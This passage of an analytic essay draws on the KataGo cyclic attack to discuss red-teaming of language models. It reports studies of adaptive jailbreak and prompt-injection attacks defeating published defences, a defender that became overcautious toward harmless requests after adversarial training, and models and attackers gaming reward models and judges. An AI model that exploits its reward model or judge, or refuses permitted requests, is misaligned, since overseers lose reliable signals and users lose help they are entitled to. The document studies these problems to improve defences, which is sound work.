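A single case also cannot show how often heavily used systems have such hidden weaknesses. The record for image classifiers is longer. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts over thirty peer-reviewed defences against misleading images that later proved ineffective. But researchers choose which defences to attack, and they probably publish successes more readily than failures, so this count is not a failure rate either.

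The formula applies to automated searches too. The team nearly cancelled the run that found the cyclic attack, and would then have missed it.

### Searching again after a change

The cyclic attack appeared only after the team had blocked the pass attack, and the patch they used to block it created a new weakness in seki. A red team therefore has reason to search again after every repair, because the old failure may have hidden another and the repair may have added one.

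A new version of a system also needs a new search. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. An automated attacker tried to get each model to comply, and five other language models judged the apparent successes. Franco counted only those that at least four rated harmful.

Franco used two attack methods against all three models. With these methods, 5.76 per cent of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, 2.72 per cent against Fable 5, and 8.19 per cent against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. He tested Fable 5.1 later and with a different attacker model, so the change of attacker may explain part of the increase. Even so, a developer could not have relied on Fable 5's low rate to predict how Fable 5.1 would do.

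### Old attacks and new attackers

By May 2023, training had made KataGo resistant to the original adversary, but not to a fine-tuned version of it. Anyone who had tested the defence only against the original adversary would have concluded that it worked.

Developers of defences for language models have often made this mistake. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences. Some are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to give harmful help it should refuse. Others are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or web page, so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of its user.

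Most of the original tests had used fixed collections of known attacks or general-purpose attack programs with little computing power, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack method to suit each defence, let it revise its attempts based on the results, and gave it much more computing power. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most defences.

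*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against prompt injection with a much more limited attacker. The attacker did not know which defence the agent was using, could observe only how often an attack succeeded, and had six rounds to improve the attack. The table compares the fixed attacks in both studies with the adaptive ones, which respond to the defence.

| Study | Model | Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
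|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Extra training against injections | 5% | 96% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard, a filter | 0% | 71% |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | PIGuard, a filter | 0% | 28.0% |
| Ma and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | PIGuard, a filter | 0% | 4.6% |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | DataFilter, a filter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

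The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a useless defence could have received a perfect score on that model.

The results for PIGuard also depend heavily on the attacker. The studies used different models and tasks, but Nasr and colleagues also allowed up to 800 queries per scenario and let their attacker see the filter's confidence score. A measured success rate, like the measured exploitability of a Go program, is only a lower limit on what a better attacker could achieve.

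Franco found a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks on much newer models. In about 47,000 attempts against each model, fixed disguises for harmful requests succeeded 0.17 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.04 per cent against Fable 5. An adaptive search succeeded on 8.52 per cent of requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.02 per cent against Fable 5. Its successes usually came within the first one or two revisions, so the attacker did not need a long search to do better than the fixed disguises.

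Some defences did work. Four of those that Ma and colleagues tested limit what an agent may do, whatever text it reads. Against three of them, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, attacks succeeded at most 11 per cent of the time for every type of task. The fourth, CaMeL, was the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced the agent's ability to do ordinary work more than any other defence. DRIFT lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 18 percentage points on one model and 25 on another, while Progent and ROPE lowered it by at most 7 points.

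These defences are an exception to the pattern in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Nasr and colleagues left out a group of them, including CaMeL, because the paper's attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The 12 defences they tested are therefore not a fair sample of those a developer could use.

The patch against early passing worked in a similar way. It took away the move that the attack needed, which slightly weakened KataGo, but did not teach it to recognise the attack. Nobody could write such a simple rule against the cyclic attack, because KataGo cannot play Go without connecting its stones.

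### Training attacker and defender together

In KataGo's nine rounds of attack and defence, the adversary and the victim took turns to train. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained two language models at the same time in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. The attacker rewords a request without changing its intent, and the defender answers. A third model, the judge, compares pairs of results and selects which ones each side learns from. Some of the requests are harmless, so the defender cannot succeed by refusing everything.

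Go is zero-sum, but the game Paulus and colleagues use to train an attacker against a defender is not. If every bad answer counted as a win for the attacker, it could learn to make the defender produce gibberish. They therefore reward the attacker for getting the defender to treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful.

The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Three standard adaptive attacks succeeded 45.0, 48.8 and 61.6 per cent of the time before the training, and 7.2, 10.0 and 25.3 per cent afterwards. To test whether the attacker's learning mattered, the researchers also trained a defender against an attacker that did not improve. That defender failed on 16.6 per cent of the prompts in one safety test, compared with 8.5 per cent for the defender trained against a learning attacker. The difference was smaller in two other tests.

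Training the two together therefore helped, but part of the improvement may come from excessive caution. After training, a defender based on Llama 3.1 8B answered only 69.9 per cent of one set of harmless requests, down from 98.8 per cent. The defender based on Qwen still answered 94.4 per cent.

Paulus and colleagues also did not report the hardest test used in Go, which is to train a new attacker against the finished defender. They used standard attacks with default settings and the attacker that had trained alongside the defender. KataGo's ninth-round victim usually beat all the earlier adversaries, yet at 512 visits it lost most of its games to two new ones. Until someone runs a similar test on the language model, its low failure rates are evidence of progress only against known methods.

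### Several failures, not one

The first search for weaknesses in KataGo focused on one exploit because that exploit kept winning. One commenter, who compared the project with DeepMind's earlier attack on AlphaZero, considered this a fault in the search methods. He argued that a search should produce a list of distinct exploits, and suggested keeping a population of attackers or rewarding an attacker for doing something new.

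Later work on KataGo gives him some support. When Tseng and colleagues continued training finished adversaries that captured rings, they got only more ring attacks. Training from an early version of such an adversary led to the gift attack as well as another ring attack.

Nasr and colleagues built variety into their search for attacks on language models. Their program sorts candidate attacks into cells by length and by how much they differ from the others, then keeps the best one in each cell, so a strong attack doesn't replace a weaker one of a different kind. They found that this worked better than a simpler search in a few settings, but did not think the choice of method mattered very much.

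A list of distinct failures is also more useful than an average. In Franco's tests, the three models failed on largely different subjects. Opus 4.8 was weaker on technical requests, such as those about malicious software, while Fable 5.1 was weaker on requests involving psychological manipulation. Ma and colleagues found that an agent's risk depends on how precisely the user describes the task. With PIGuard installed on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded 17.3 per cent of the time when the user had specified everything, and 54.2 per cent when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document asked for. The overall rate of 28.0 per cent does not show this difference, much as KataGo's Elo rating did not show its weakness with rings.

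### People and automated searches

A program found the cyclic attack, but Pelrine turned it into a general method and online players found new kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged. These results support using a program to search for attacks and then having people work out what it has found.

People may also be better at the search itself in other fields. Nasr and colleagues held a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 by attacking AI agents. In 29 scenarios, the contestants faced the same combinations of model and defence as the automated search.

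| Attacker | Scenarios in which it succeeded |
|---|---|
| All contestants together | 100% |
| Best contestant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, up to 800 queries | 69% |

The first comparison favours the contestants, because a success by any one of them counted for the whole group. If 100 people each had a 5 per cent chance of solving a scenario, at least one would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. The automated search ran only once on each scenario, and Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have helped it considerably.

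The automated search compares better with individual contestants. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios, and the search did better than two of them. Contestants also put more effort into some scenarios than others. The contest shows that a large group of motivated people can find failures that one automated run misses, but not that a typical expert is better than the automated search.

The contestants who broke the agents were trying to do so, had a prize to win, and learned within minutes whether an attempt had worked. Most of KataGo's users weren't trying to break it and didn't get such quick feedback, and years of their use revealed nothing. The contest therefore supports the view that they missed the cyclic attack mainly for these reasons, and not because people are simply bad at finding such attacks.

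When Nasr and colleagues quickly inspected the attacks from the automated search on language models, they noticed no completely new strategy, only kinds already described in research or online. The adversary in Go, by contrast, found one that people had not thought of using. Against image classifiers, simple programs have broken defences far more effectively than any person could. Whether people or programs find more seems to depend on the kind of system, so a red team has good reason to use both.

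This balance may have shifted since the 2025 contest, because the automated search uses a language model to write its attacks. Ma and colleagues expect their method to work better as such models improve.

### Where the analogy with Go breaks down

The adversary learned from the final result of each game, which the rules determine exactly. Nobody had to know that rings were dangerous, or even have a theory of what might be wrong with KataGo.

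Suppose the team had instead used an evaluator to score the adversary's position during each game. The obvious choice would have been KataGo, the strongest program available. But KataGo estimated that it had a high chance of winning until shortly before the capture, so the search would have discarded cyclic attacks in their early stages. A search guided by an evaluator finds only attacks that the evaluator scores well, and the evaluator may share the weakness that the search is supposed to find.

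Red teams that test language models often have to rely on such judges. Franco's attacks used a quick automatic scorer to identify possible successes, which the panel of five models then checked. The panel confirmed 15.5 per cent of the scorer's reported successes for one attack on Opus 4.8 and 93.8 per cent for one on Fable 5.1. The judges also disagreed with one another. Of the 6,840 answers they examined, the strictest judge rated 66.5 per cent harmful and the most lenient 20.0 per cent.

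The panel saw only the answers the scorer had flagged, so it could remove false alarms but could not add any harmful answers the scorer had missed to the results. Human checks have the same limit whenever people look only at what a machine has selected.

An attacker may also learn to raise its score without causing a real failure. Nasr and colleagues saw this with one defence, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand. Even in Go, the gift adversary exploited its scoring by stalling until the move limit.

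Some tests of AI agents are closer to Go because a program can check whether the agent has sent a message or changed a file. These checks are not perfect, and Nasr and colleagues needed human judges to settle disputed cases. Researchers also have to decide in advance which actions count as failures, and a check for a forbidden payment detects only one way an agent could do harm. In Go, a loss counts as a failure whatever bad moves led to it.

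Go programs are also easy to test repeatedly. The cyclic adversary played about a million games, and none had any effect outside the computer. Chatbots are easy to test repeatedly too, and most of the automated searches by Nasr and colleagues stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. But red teams cannot run a million trials of an agent that works for days on each task or controls equipment in a factory. They would have to use a simulation, which may leave out the conditions that cause the failure.

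The victim was fixed, and the adversary could run the victim's network any number of times. A developer can create the same conditions by freezing a model before release and letting a red team query it freely. Outside testers usually have less access, and the system may change while they are testing it. Against one defence, the attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95 per cent of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. An attacker who knows how a defence works might therefore succeed where a red team without that knowledge failed.

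### Is this only a curiosity about Go?

In a 2023 online discussion, one commenter called the attack a curiosity at best. He thought the cause was probably known and expected new training to remove the weakness. As of May 2024, however, KataGo still lost to the attack when the ring was larger.

Kovařík, who had helped exploit AlphaZero at Connect Four, gave a more general reply. He accepted that people might never find another weakness in Go programs after a repair, but thought this would be because few had a reason to look. Perhaps nobody would have found even this one if Gleave had not devoted his doctoral research to such failures. Kovařík doubted that the commenter would bet at odds of a thousand to one against a new weakness being found if researchers spent 50 working years looking for one.

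He also pointed out that most people interested in these attacks don't care about Go. They use it as an example of a problem they expect in other deep learning systems, including some whose failures would be serious. He thought anyone who expects enough training to solve the problem should predict which systems will no longer have it. He suspected that many people in 2015 would have accepted that image classifiers were vulnerable to such attacks but ruled them out for a vastly superhuman Go program.

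Kovařík, who defended the project, found the result impressive but unsurprising, and asked why people would care about further examples if they did not care about this one. He also thought researchers should ask when such failures matter. For KataGo they matter very little, since the worst outcome is a lost game. The case is evidence about how failures stay hidden, but red teams need other evidence to decide how much harm a failure would do.

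A better objection is that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. KataGo learned only from games against itself, in which large rings almost never occurred. Language models learn from text by many people, and developers often train them on known attacks. Even among game-playing programs, those trained by other methods may have fewer such weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues mention counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program repeatedly adjusts its strategy according to how much better its other options would have done. Programs using it have beaten professional poker players.

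There are also reasons to expect Go programs to be less vulnerable than other systems. Tseng and colleagues point out that KataGo is much further above human level than most AI systems, and that an opponent can influence it only by making legal moves. The goal of Go is also to beat any opponent, so robustness is part of the goal, whereas making an image classifier more robust can reduce its accuracy on ordinary images.

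These considerations support opposite conclusions, and it is hard to say which matter more, so evidence from other systems is a better guide. Image classifiers and language models don't learn from self-play, yet adaptive attacks have broken many of their defences too. Go programs are therefore unlikely to be the only systems with failures that ordinary tests miss. Their failure may still be unusually extreme, since a program that beats every professional loses to an opponent that beginners can beat.

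### When the victim supervises another AI

A weakness like KataGo's could matter more if the vulnerable system supervises another AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training language models, people compare a model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model rates highly.

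Training a language model against a reward model resembles victim-play, with the reward model as the victim. If the reward model gives high ratings to some kinds of bad answers, training may lead the language model to produce them. Gleave and his colleagues warned that many proposals for making AI systems behave as intended depend on a helper AI in this way, and that the main system could learn to exploit the helper instead of doing its task.

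Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that this was a serious problem. When the language model learns to exploit the reward model, people can rate the new answers and correct the reward model. The language model may then find another weakness, and people can correct that too. In his view, the main drawback is that training needs more human ratings, and companies already have commercial reasons to reduce that need. He also saw no strong reason to think that learning an occasional exploit would change how the model behaves more generally.

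Gleave mostly agreed about ordinary RLHF. At worst, he thought, the training might move from one exploit to the next and never settle, which would make it useless but probably not dangerous. He was more worried about how much human feedback it would need. If the number of ratings needed grew exponentially with task difficulty rather than in proportion to it, some tasks would become impractical to supervise. Developers might train systems for those tasks anyway, using less reliable measures of success.

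Greenblatt and Gleave disagreed most about tasks that are too complex for people to judge. Greenblatt thought a similar argument would cover methods in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. Gleave replied that people can't correct the reward model if they can't recognise a bad answer. He considered having the supervising system output "I don't know" when an input might be an attempt to exploit it, and using other methods to deal with those cases. This might be easier than making the supervisor fully robust, but he thought detecting such inputs was also far from solved.

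The Go experiments offer each of them some support. In Go, finding new attacks took far more compute than defending against them. In RLHF, the language model finds the exploits during normal training, so the supervisor gets a steady supply of examples with little extra effort. Repeated correction is therefore more practical than it was in Go, as Greenblatt's argument requires.

But every correction to KataGo relied on a reliable verdict, either from the final score or from an expert who could see that the ring was dead. KataGo's own evaluation would not have provided one. Gleave is concerned about situations where no reliable verdict is available, which the Go experiments never tested.

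Paulus and colleagues give a small example of how much the judge can matter. In one version of their training, the judge scored each answer separately instead of comparing two answers. Rewards during training looked higher, though they came from different judges and were not directly comparable. But on an independent safety test, the defender trained this way failed 14.1 per cent of the time, compared with 4.7 per cent for the one trained with comparisons. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to exploit the separate scores. They could detect the problem because they had an independent test, which is harder to arrange when neither people nor other systems can reliably tell a good answer from a bad one.
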